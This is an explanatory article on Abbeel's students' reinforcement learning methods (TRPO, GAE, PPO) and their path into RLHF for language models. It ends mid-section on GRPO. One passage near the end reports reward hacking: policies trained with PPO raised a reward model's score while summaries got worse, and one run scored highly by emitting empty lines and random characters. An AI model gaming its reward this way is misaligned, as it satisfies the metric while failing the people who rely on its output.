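# Pieter Abbeel and deep reinforcement learning: TRPO, GAE, MAML and domain randomization

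## What problem were Abbeel and his students working on, and who did what?

Pieter Abbeel (born 1977) is a Belgian professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, known for his work on robotics and deep reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, gets a score for the result, and changes so that high scores come more often. In deep reinforcement learning, the actions are chosen by a neural network, a formula with thousands or more adjustable numbers (its parameters) arranged in layers.

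Between 2015 and 2017, Abbeel co-wrote four papers in or near deep reinforcement learning, each of which introduced a method. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how much a network's behavior can change in one update. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) reduces the noise in judging which actions were good. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a network so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. Domain randomization randomly varies a simulator so that what a network learns there still works in the real world.

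This work addressed an old problem in robotics, which was how to make robots useful in unpredictable surroundings. In an interview with the magazine Communications of the ACM, Abbeel said that engineers have usually arranged a factory so that everything repeats in exactly the same way, then programmed the robots with a fixed sequence of motions. That is enough for a car plant but of little use anywhere less predictable. He thought robots would have to adapt, and therefore to learn.

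Abbeel saw two ways for robots to learn a task. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, but the demonstrations have to cover a wide range of situations, and when the environment changes, they have almost always missed something. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task without a demonstration and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Abbeel thinks robots should learn from demonstrations first and then practice through reinforcement learning. TRPO and GAE are methods for reinforcement learning, while MAML and domain randomization also have uses outside it.

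### A simulated robot learning to walk

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced TRPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* and tested it on tasks like teaching a two-legged robot to walk in a physics simulator. At first, the robot falls over immediately. The definitions they set out in the paper are the standard ones.

The *state* is the full description of the robot at one instant, including the angle of each joint and how fast it is turning. An *action* is what the motors do next. After each action, the simulator calculates the new state and a *reward*, a number given by a formula the researcher chose in advance. For walking, the reward might be the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The *policy*, here the neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. It uses probabilities so that the robot sometimes tries different actions in the same state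 and can find out which work better.

The *return* is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Two other quantities help in that search. The *value function* gives the expected return from a state under the current policy. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return from taking it in that state and following the policy afterwards, minus the state's value.

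Suppose the robot is tilting forward and has only two options. It can swing its free leg forward, which the policy does 40% of the time, or brace, which it does the other 60%. If swinging leads to an average return of 46 and bracing to an average return of 36, the value of the state is 0.4 × 46 + 0.6 × 36 = 40. Subtracting this value from each return gives swinging an advantage of +6 and bracing an advantage of −4. The negative advantage shows that bracing is the worse choice, which isn't clear from its positive return alone.

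### The policy gradient

The next step is to turn advantages into changes to the network. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the expected return rises. Up to a constant factor, and with later states counted for less, it is

gradient = average of [ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

where the average runs over the states s that the robot visits and the actions a that it takes there. A(s, a) is the advantage, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. So each action the robot took pulls the parameters its own way, in proportion to its advantage. Swinging the leg pulls towards more swinging with a weight of 6. Bracing has a negative advantage, which turns its pull around, and the parameters move away from it.

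The logarithm corrects for how often each action appears in the data. Its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and without that division a common action would become more probable simply because it appears more often.

The formula contains no derivative of the physics, so nobody has to write down how the return depends on the exact angle at which a foot meets the floor. It is enough to run the robot and record what happens. An algorithm of this type therefore runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the advantages, averages, moves the parameters a little, and repeats with a fresh batch.

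### Why this was hard to get working

Derivative-free optimization, which changes a policy's parameters and checks whether the score goes up, often did as well as gradient methods or better, even though a gradient carries information about every parameter at once and should in theory have had a clear advantage. Derivative-free methods were hard to beat at Tetris, a classic benchmark, and had produced good simulated walking when researchers designed a compact policy by hand for them to tune. Schulman and colleagues call this "unsatisfying". They also describe policies with tens of thousands of parameters as a major challenge for earlier methods that, like theirs, learn without a model of the physics.

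In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto showed how good a deep network could become at recognizing images, given enough examples. Abbeel told Communications of the ACM that he and his student John Schulman then began putting deep networks inside their reinforcement learning algorithms, and found those algorithms "much more brittle". In supervised learning, which Hinton's group had used, each input comes with a label, and Abbeel said the network only has to find the pattern that connects them, whereas a robot has to learn to run without ever having done it. He said the robot's trials give it little signal and "an awful lot of noise".

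In the tilting robot example, swinging the leg has a true advantage of +6, but the algorithm has to estimate that figure from noisy returns. Some episodes end in an immediate fall, while others go on for hundreds of steps. If the returns have a standard deviation of 30, the estimate still has a standard error of 6 after 25 tries, as large as the advantage itself. Reducing the error to 0.6 takes 2,500 tries, and that is for one action in one state. And if the robot falls at step 200 because of a stumble at step 150, the algorithm can't use the return alone to distinguish the stumble from the 49 blameless actions after it.

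The other difficulty was choosing the step size. A gradient describes the slope at the current policy, and the slope changes as the policy moves. Schulman and colleagues use data from the old policy to estimate the new policy's return, and show that the estimate and the true return have the same value and slope at the starting point. A sufficiently small step that improves the estimate therefore also improves the true return, but the result does not offer "any guidance on how big of a step to take". Very small steps are safe but may make learning very slow.

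Large steps can do damage that is hard to repair. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability that the robot swings its leg rather than braces, by the usual formula 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, both actions have a probability of 50%. If a noisy batch wrongly makes bracing look better, a step of 0.4 in that direction leaves the robot swinging its leg 40% of the time, so the next batch has plenty of evidence to correct the mistake. A step of 5 leaves it swinging its leg about once in 150 visits, so the next batch has almost no evidence that swinging is better. The gradient is also about 38 times weaker than at θ = 0, because in this formula it shrinks as the policy nears certainty.

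Supervised learning doesn't really have this problem, because a bad update to a network leaves its training data, such as a set of labeled photographs, unchanged. A walking policy is trained on data collected by running it, so if an update makes it worse at walking, the new data will mostly be examples of falling over.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To limit the step, one first needs a way to say how large it is. The parameters are a poor guide, since the same change in θ can alter behavior a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where it starts. A better measure compares the two policies' probabilities directly. The *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) from an old policy to a new one, in a given state, is the sum over all actions of

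old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. If the old policy is 50/50 and the new one is 60/40, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116, or about 0.02. For the disastrous step above, from 50/50 to roughly 99.3/0.7, it is about 1.8. That step in θ was about twelve times as long as the harmless one, but its divergence is about ninety times as large.

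The divergence produced by a shift of ten percentage points also depends on the starting probabilities. Going from 89/11 to 99/1 gives a divergence of 0.17, eight times that of going from 50/50 to 60/40, because the less likely action has become eleven times rarer. The divergence also depends on the order in which the policies are compared, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. Measured from the new policy to the old, the disastrous step comes to about 0.65. TRPO limits the divergence from the old policy to the new.

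### The author lists

| Method | Year | Authors, in printed order |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2015 | John Schulman, Sergey Levine, Philipp Moritz, Michael Jordan, Pieter Abbeel |
| GAE | 2015 | John Schulman, Philipp Moritz, Sergey Levine, Michael Jordan, Pieter Abbeel |
| MAML | 2017 | Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine |
| Domain randomization | 2017 | Josh Tobin, Rachel Fong, Alex Ray, Jonas Schneider, Wojciech Zaremba, Pieter Abbeel |

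In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most hands-on work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who ran the group. By that convention, TRPO and GAE are mainly the work of Schulman, who wrote them as a doctoral student in Abbeel's lab. MAML is mainly the work of Finn, also a doctoral student of Abbeel's, and domain randomization is mainly Tobin's. Abbeel is never the first author, but he is the only person listed on all four papers, and Levine is listed on three.

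The convention is loose, though, and is an especially poor guide to what an adviser contributed. A professor listed last may have supplied the central idea and argued over every proof, or may have found the money and read the draft. MAML has two senior authors, and we can probably infer very little about how they divided the work from the fact that Levine is listed after Abbeel.

Abbeel told Communications of the ACM that "my student John Schulman and I" worked out how to quantify the region in which a gradient can be trusted, so he claims a share in the idea behind TRPO. This is one participant's recollection, in a short interview about his own career, and it leaves out the paper's other three authors. It is still better evidence of who did what than the order of names on the paper.

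### Abbeel's career and present posts

Abbeel came to these problems through robotics. He was Andrew Ng's first doctoral student at Stanford, where he finished a doctorate in 2008 on apprenticeship learning and reinforcement learning for robot control. The tasks his robots have learned include helicopter aerobatics, tying knots and organizing laundry, according to a profile by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. In 2008 he moved to Berkeley and founded the Robot Learning Lab there. The TRPO paper gives a Berkeley address for all five authors. In 2016 he joined OpenAI, then a young research laboratory, while keeping his Berkeley post, and the MAML paper lists both affiliations for him.

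In 2017 Abbeel and three of his students founded Covariant, a company that builds software for warehouse robots. His reasons for choosing warehouses show that learned behavior was still far from dependable. He told Communications of the ACM that they wanted work where a person could deal with a robot's failures later, because human backup in real time removes most of the value of automation. Picking items up and putting them down met that requirement, and customers' robots would supply data for further training.

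Amazon licensed Covariant's models and hired its founders, including Abbeel, in August 2024. On 17 December 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy told staff in a memo published by Amazon that Abbeel would lead the frontier model research team, which builds the base model for Amazon's general-purpose AI, while continuing his work with the robotics team. Jassy cited his expertise in generative AI and reinforcement learning. Press reports disagree about his formal title. Fortune's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (2025) calls him an Amazon Distinguished Scientist, while CIO Dive calls him an Amazon Scholar. Both call him a professor, so he had not left Berkeley.

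On 1 December 2026, the team released Ergo, a model for software engineering and office tasks whose weights anyone can download (Amazon, 2026). The announcement is signed by "Amazon Frontier Model Research" rather than Abbeel, so the memo from a year earlier remains the strongest evidence of his own position.

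## How do TRPO and GAE make learning by trial and error stable?

TRPO limits the size of each policy update. It needs an estimate of each action's advantage, and GAE supplies that estimate and reduces its noise.

### Predicting a new policy's return from old data

Suppose the robot has just finished a batch of episodes. Before changing its policy, one would like to know what return the changed policy would get. There is an exact formula for this:

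new return = old return + Σ ρ_new(s) × Σ π_new(a | s) × A_old(s, a)

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. ρ_new(s) is how often the new policy visits state s, with later visits counted for less, and A_old is the advantage under the old policy. The formula adds up how much better the new policy's choices are than the old policy's in the states the robot reaches under the new policy.

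But nobody knows which states those are until the robot has tried the new policy. Schulman and colleagues therefore replace ρ_new with ρ_old, as if both policies visited the same states. This gives the *surrogate objective*, which they can estimate from the old data by weighting each recorded action by the new policy's probability for that action divided by the old policy's. If the old policy swings the leg 40% of the time and the new one would swing it 50% of the time, each recorded swing counts 1.25 times and each recorded brace 0.83 times.

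The surrogate becomes inaccurate when the new policy takes the robot into states that the old policy rarely reached. For example, a robot that swings its leg more often will also be in mid-stride more often, and the old data contain little about how well it performs from that position.

### A bound on the error

The central theorem of the TRPO paper limits how wrong the surrogate can be:

true return ≥ surrogate − C × maximum KL, where C = 4εγ/(1−γ)²

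The maximum KL is the KL divergence between the two policies in the state where it is largest. ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

In one of the paper's two proofs of the bound, both policies run with the same random numbers, so they choose the same action except with a small probability α. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first time they disagree and is wrong only if they disagree again later. The chance of two disagreements is roughly proportional to α², so halving the change in the policy cuts the possible error to about a quarter but only halves the expected gain. If the change is small enough, the gain is therefore larger than the error.

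At the old policy, the divergence is zero, so the right-hand side equals the true return. A new policy that raises the right-hand side must therefore also raise the true return. If each update maximizes the right-hand side, the true return never falls.

Sham Kakade and John Langford proved a similar bound in 2002, and Schulman and colleagues build on it. The earlier bound covers only mixtures, in which the robot follows the old policy most of the time and another policy the rest. Mixtures are awkward to use in practice, and the TRPO paper extends the bound to any policy that assigns probabilities to actions.

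### From the penalty to a trust region

With γ at 0.99, C is 39,600ε, which makes the penalty far too severe. Suppose the tilting robot faced the same choice at every step, with an advantage of +6 for swinging its leg and −4 for bracing. Then ε is 6 and C is 237,600. Raising the probability of swinging by x adds 1,000x to the surrogate, because each step gains 10x and the discount weights sum to 100. The penalty is about 495,000x². The best trade-off is at x = 0.001, so a whole batch of episodes would raise the robot's probability of swinging its leg from 40% to only 40.1%. *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies* (Sun, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) uses a sharper inequality to halve the constant in the bound, but here that would only raise the probability to 40.2%.

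Schulman and colleagues replace the penalty with a limit. They maximize the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence, averaged over the visited states, at or below δ, which they set to 0.01 in all their experiments. The policies within this limit make up the *trust region*. In the example, the robot can now go from 40% to about 47% in one update, a step roughly 70 times as long.

Checking the limit doesn't require a model of the physics. In their lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Schulman (2017) show that the physics cancels out of the divergence, because an action has the same consequences whichever policy chose it.

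Each update then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate the advantages.
2. Calculate the gradient g of the surrogate, and treat the surrogate as a straight slope.
3. Approximate the divergence by a quadratic formula. Its matrix A, the Fisher information matrix, describes how quickly behavior changes in each direction of parameter space.
4. Solve As = g for the search direction s. This favors changes that raise the surrogate a lot for little change in behavior.
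5. Take the longest step along s that the quadratic formula allows, which is √(2δ / sᵀAs) times s.
6. Check the actual surrogate and the actual divergence. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence is over the limit, shorten the step and check again.

The walker's network has 8,206 parameters, so A has about 67 million entries. The *conjugate gradient* method doesn't require writing out A, only calculating its products with particular vectors. Ten rounds were enough, and the products could be calculated from a tenth of the data. The final check is a *line search*. Schulman and colleagues report that without it, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

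TRPO's search direction also comes from earlier work, Kakade's *natural gradient*. Natural gradient implementations usually multiply that direction by a fixed number, whereas TRPO recalculates the step length at every update to keep the divergence within a fixed limit. Schulman and colleagues cite several earlier methods with similar limits.

### Is improvement guaranteed?

The paper lists three differences between the practical algorithm and the theorem. The algorithm replaces the theorem's penalty on divergence with a fixed limit. It limits the average divergence rather than the maximum, so behavior can change a great deal in a few states. It also uses estimated advantages instead of the exact ones the theorem assumes.

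Abbeel told Communications of the ACM that after a TRPO step within the trust region, "it's a guaranteed improvement." According to the paper's abstract, TRPO only "tends to give monotonic improvement", meaning that the return usually doesn't fall from one update to the next. The abstract is right, since the proof of guaranteed improvement covers a version of the algorithm that is too slow to use.

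Later work closed part of the gap. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) gives a worst case for a TRPO step that limits the average divergence. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), with Abbeel as last author, proves that one trust-region step can lower the return by at most √(2δ) × γε/(1−γ)². Here ε is the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state, again ignoring the sign. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 1,400ε.

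For the robot that moves from 40% to 47%, ε is 0.7, so the limit is a loss of 980. But even a robot that always braced would lose only 400. A smaller δ lowers the limit on the possible loss, but at the setting used in the experiments the limit is too high to be of much use.

### What TRPO learned

The case for TRPO therefore rests mostly on experiments. Schulman and colleagues ran each algorithm five times on three simulated robots: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The reward was forward speed minus effort, with a bonus for the hopper while it stayed up and a penalty for the walker when its feet hit the ground hard. The researchers built no knowledge of balance or stepping into the networks.

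TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The natural gradient learned to swim but never to hop or walk forward, even though the researchers tried a range of step sizes and kept the best. This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the two methods differ only in how they set the step size. Two derivative-free methods also did poorly on the larger problems.

The paper has less evidence for using the average divergence instead of the maximum. The maximum was manageable only on cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, with a policy of six parameters. Learning there was somewhat slower with the maximum than with the average.

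TRPO also needed a lot of data. The hopper and the walker each used a million simulated steps per update for 200 updates, or 200 million steps.

The other test used seven Atari games, with the screen image as input. The researchers tried two ways of collecting data. The *single path* version plays ordinary episodes. The *vine* version returns to states it has already visited and tries several actions from each, which gives less noisy estimates but usually requires a simulator. The table compares both with deep Q-learning, a 2013 method that learns the value of each action directly.

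| Game | Deep Q-learning | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 1,425.2 | 859.5 |
| Breakout | 168.0 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 470 | 534.6 | 430.8 |
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 1,908.6 | 788.4 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 568.4 | 450.2 |

The better TRPO version beat deep Q-learning on four of the seven games, three of them narrowly, and lost badly on Breakout and Beam Rider. A third method, combining tree search with supervised learning, scored higher than TRPO on all seven. Schulman and colleagues ran each version only once per game and warn that scores vary substantially between runs, so the narrow differences mean little. The results still show that one algorithm, not designed for Atari, could learn both to walk and to play games from images.

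### How GAE estimates an advantage

A trust region limits the harm from a bad update but doesn't improve the estimates the update is based on. The single path version in the TRPO paper scores an action by adding up all the discounted rewards that followed it, including rewards the action didn't affect, which add noise. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) reduces this noise with a second neural network that learns to estimate the value function V.

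The building block is the difference between what the network expected before an action and what it expects one step later:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at step t. (The literature also uses δ for TRPO's limit, which is unrelated.) If V is exact, δ_t equals, on average, the advantage of the action at step t. When the robot stumbles at step 150 and falls at step 200, a network that has learned to recognize a stumble lowers its estimate immediately, so δ is negative at step 150. δ then stays near zero for the next 49 actions, which did not cause the fall.

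In practice V is only an approximation, so it may be safer to wait and see more real rewards before relying on it. An estimate that waits k steps is

δ_t + γδ_{t+1} + … + γ^(k−1) δ_{t+k−1}

When one writes this out, the values in between cancel, leaving k real rewards, plus the discounted value of the state reached after them, minus V(s_t).

GAE averages the estimates for every k. It gives the one-step estimate a weight of 1−λ, the two-step estimate (1−λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1−λ)λ², and so on, where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. The term γ^l δ_{t+l} appears in every estimate that waits more than l steps. Its total weight is therefore (1−λ)(λ^l + λ^(l+1) + …), which equals λ^l. So the whole average reduces to

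advantage estimate = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

or the sum of (γλ)^l × δ_{t+l} over all l from zero upward.

Here is an episode of three steps with γ = 1. The value after the last step is zero because the episode is over.

| Step | Reward | Value before | Value after | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

At λ = 0, the first action's advantage is the first δ, −0.1. At λ = 0.5, it is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.15. At λ = 1, it is −0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is the actual return of 1 minus the expected 0.5. So the choice of λ determines whether the first action becomes more or less likely.

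The better answer depends on how much one trusts the value network. At λ = 0, the estimate uses a single reward, so it has little noise. But if the 0.4 was too low, the first action gets unfair blame in every batch until the network improves. This is *bias*, an error that doesn't average out with more data. At λ = 1, errors in the value network cause no bias, but the estimate includes the luck of every later step. It also includes the effects of later actions, and the first action may have been a mistake that the second one made up for. Values of λ in between have a little of both problems.

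The discount factor γ also reduces noise by giving distant rewards less weight, but it introduces bias even when the value network is perfect, whereas λ does so only when the network is wrong. Schulman and colleagues think this is probably why the best λ turned out to be much lower than the best γ. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a δ from 50 steps later counts for about 5% of its full value, compared with about 61% with γ alone.

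They also update the policy before the value network. If the value network were updated first and fitted the new batch perfectly, every δ could be zero and the policy would have nothing to learn from.

The paper credits the formula to Hajime Kimura and Shigenobu Kobayashi (1998) and Paweł Wawrzyński (2009), who had used it in algorithms that update as they go along. Schulman and colleagues claim a more general analysis as their own, which also covers methods like TRPO that learn from whole batches.

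### What GAE added in practice

The GAE experiments used TRPO for the policy updates and varied γ and λ. On cart-pole, λ between 0.92 and 0.99 gave the best results, averaged over 21 random seeds.

A harder test used a simulated two-legged robot in three dimensions, with 10 motors and a state of 33 numbers. Over nine runs, the best λ was between 0.96 and 0.99, and after 1,000 updates the robot ran with a fast and stable gait. Each update used 50,000 steps of a hundredth of a second, so training took 5.8 days of simulated time, which a 16-core computer completed in about two hours. The researchers thought a real robot could plausibly learn this way, if someone found a way to reset it after each fall and keep it from damaging itself.

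λ didn't matter equally everywhere. A four-legged robot did best at 0.96, but when the two-legged robot had to get up off the floor, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. The value network helped in both cases.

### Do the methods work for the reasons given?

The International Conference on Machine Learning's *Test of Time Award* page lists the TRPO paper as a 2025 honorable mention. The award went to a paper on batch normalization, a technique for training deep networks faster. By 2025, several groups had questioned whether TRPO's theory explains its success.

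The main criticism comes from Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They examined TRPO and PPO, its simpler successor, on simulated walking and hopping tasks, with about 2,000 steps per update. Gradients from these batches often pointed in very different directions from a near-exact gradient computed from ten million steps, and the correlation was sometimes zero or negative. The value networks were off by about 50%. Later in training, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward.

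The original TRPO experiments used 50,000 steps per update for the swimmer and a million for the other two robots, up to about 500 times as many as Ilyas and colleagues' standard batch. When Ilyas and colleagues used far more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much more closely, although PPO's still did not. So the criticism applies more to how people later used these methods than to the 2015 experiments. The value networks also helped despite being inaccurate, since policies trained without any such baseline earned almost ten times less reward. But nobody has explained why training works as well as it does with such poor gradients, and the theorem can't explain it because it assumes exact advantages.

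Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, go further and argue that the trust region isn't the main reason TRPO and PPO succeed. They point out that TRPO's approximations make it always try the largest step the region allows, while the theory guarantees improvement only for small steps. They think it matters more that both methods train the value network for longer between policy updates. When they gave the plain policy gradient more of that training, it matched or beat PPO on all the standard benchmarks they tried. If they are right, accurate advantage estimates, which GAE was designed to provide, matter more than limiting the step.

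This can't explain the original result on the hopper and walker, though. The TRPO paper says that in that experiment, both TRPO and the natural gradient estimated advantages from recorded returns, without training a value network. Their results differed because TRPO adjusted the length of the step. So I think the evidence supports TRPO's limit as a good way to choose a step size, at least when the advantages are noisy, but not as the guarantee that Abbeel described.

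## How did TRPO and GAE lead to RLHF and the training of language models?

TRPO finds a good step size, but its updates are complicated because each one needs the conjugate gradient method and a line search. It also doesn't work with networks that contain random noise or that share parameters between the policy and the value function. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) wanted to match TRPO's reliability with ordinary gradient steps. OpenAI later used their method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to train language models with human feedback.

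John Schulman, Filip Wolski, Prafulla Dhariwal, Alec Radford and Oleg Klimov, all of OpenAI, wrote the PPO paper. Abbeel was not a co-author, though people sometimes credit PPO to him because it grew out of TRPO and GAE and he had joined OpenAI the year before.

### How PPO limits an update

For each recorded action, PPO uses the ratio r from TRPO's surrogate objective, the action's new probability divided by its old one. It then maximizes the average of

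min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the estimated advantage. If r falls outside the range, the clip function replaces it with the nearest end of the range. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with ε at 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

The tilting robot swings its leg 40% of the time, with an advantage of +6. This is what one recorded swing adds to the objective as the new policy's probability of swinging changes:

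| New probability | r | r × A | Clipped r × A | PPO counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 48% | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Once the probability of swinging passes 48%, the recorded swings no longer push it higher. The recorded braces, which have an advantage of −4, keep raising it until it reaches 52% and bracing has fallen from 60% to 48%, where the gradient becomes zero. If an update mistakenly makes swinging less likely, PPO counts the whole loss, so later steps can correct it. TRPO's usual limit would let the same robot raise the probability of swinging to about 47%, so the two methods allow changes of similar size here.

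PPO therefore keeps TRPO's surrogate objective and the aim of staying close to the policy that collected the data. It can use GAE to estimate advantages, and the PPO paper gives a version of the formula for short stretches of an episode. PPO drops the KL limit, the Fisher matrix and the line search, and takes many small gradient steps on each batch instead of one large step.

Schulman and colleagues compared several ways to limit policy updates, using seven simulated robot tasks and scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 had an average score of 0.82. A penalty on the KL divergence scored at most 0.74, even when the algorithm kept adjusting the penalty's weight. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because the policy became far worse than random on one task. PPO also beat TRPO on almost all the tasks.

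### How much of the gain came from clipping?

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine additions in OpenAI's PPO code that the 2017 paper barely described or omitted. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, chose special starting values for the networks and sometimes lowered the learning rate during training. Engstrom and colleagues tested both TRPO and PPO with and without such additions, training at least 80 policies for each figure in the table.

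| Algorithm | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Most of PPO's gain over TRPO came from coding details that would have helped TRPO too. On the walker, PPO beats TRPO by 501 points with these details but is slightly behind without them. Removing them also shrinks PPO's lead from 470 points to 99 on the hopper and from 220 to 88 on the humanoid. TRPO with the added details does better than PPO on the humanoid.

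Engstrom and colleagues retuned the algorithm after removing the clipping, which probably explains why the last row seems to contradict the score of −0.39 without a limit. The policy learning rates they settled on were at least five times smaller than standard PPO's. The steps still have to be short, but a low learning rate can apparently keep them short without clipping. Clipping isn't a strict limit anyway. Each update starts at a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, so a large first step can go well past the clipping range, as the largest ratios in their experiments consistently did.

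### Learning the reward from people

All these experiments used a reward formula that a researcher had written. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the reward from people instead, an approach now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person watches two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the *reward model*, predicts a reward for every step. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ in the first clip and R₂ in the second, the probability that the person prefers the first is

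e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predicted reward for one option is one point higher than for another, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward.

The researchers used TRPO to train the simulated robots and advantage actor-critic, another policy gradient method, for the Atari games. Their TRPO settings include a λ of 0.97, which suggests that they also used GAE, although they don't cite it. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on all eight tasks as with the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward formula.

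Christiano and colleagues write that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task would work, so TRPO was not essential to the idea. They preferred policy gradients because these cope well with a reward that changes during training, but they had to adjust TRPO's settings to make it explore enough. They also write that their method can be seen as a case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework from a 2016 paper Abbeel co-wrote, in which a robot and a person both act to maximize the person's reward.

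### Writing text as a series of actions

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It already gives a probability for every possible next token, so it is the kind of policy TRPO requires.

| Term | Walking robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and speeds | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | Motor commands | The next token |
| Reward | Forward speed minus effort | The reward model's score for the finished text |

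In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used this setup to train models to summarize Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and then used PPO to train the summarization model to score higher on the reward model. They computed the advantage estimates for PPO with GAE, using λ = 0.95 and no discounting. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

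OpenAI then applied the method to instructions of all kinds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used for supervised training. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. They then used PPO to train the language model to score well on the reward model, with a clipping range of 0.2 and advantages estimated by GAE.

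Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the GPT-3 with 175 billion. Supervised training had already produced a large improvement before PPO added a further one.

### Two different uses of KL divergence

RLHF usually limits changes to the policy in two ways, both involving KL divergence. The first is the limit on each update that TRPO introduced and PPO approximates by clipping. It restricts how far the new policy can move from the one that produced the latest batch, and that reference policy changes throughout training. Over many updates, the tilting robot could therefore go from swinging its leg 40% of the time to 99% without ever exceeding the limit.

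The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which stays fixed. Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy on

reward model's score − β × log(current probability of the text / starting model's probability of it)

With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable loses about 0.14 points. The average penalty is β times the KL divergence from the current model to the starting one, whereas TRPO measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from producing the same kind of text every time and to keep the text similar to what the reward model has learned to judge. They credit the penalty to earlier work on dialogue by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, so it did not come from TRPO.

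The drift penalty matters because PPO raises the score it is given whether or not that score reflects what people want. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, weakening the penalty each time. The summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted score kept rising. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), early PPO runs earned high rewards by producing empty lines and random characters.

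Human preferences therefore have to enter through the reward, and it matters who provides the judgments. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure aligns the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general. PPO also made InstructGPT worse at some standard language tests. Making the drift penalty a hundred times stronger didn't fix this, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text largely did.

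### Dropping the value network, and bringing it back

With PPO, a large language model usually needs a value network about as large as itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek removed this cost with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO writes a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

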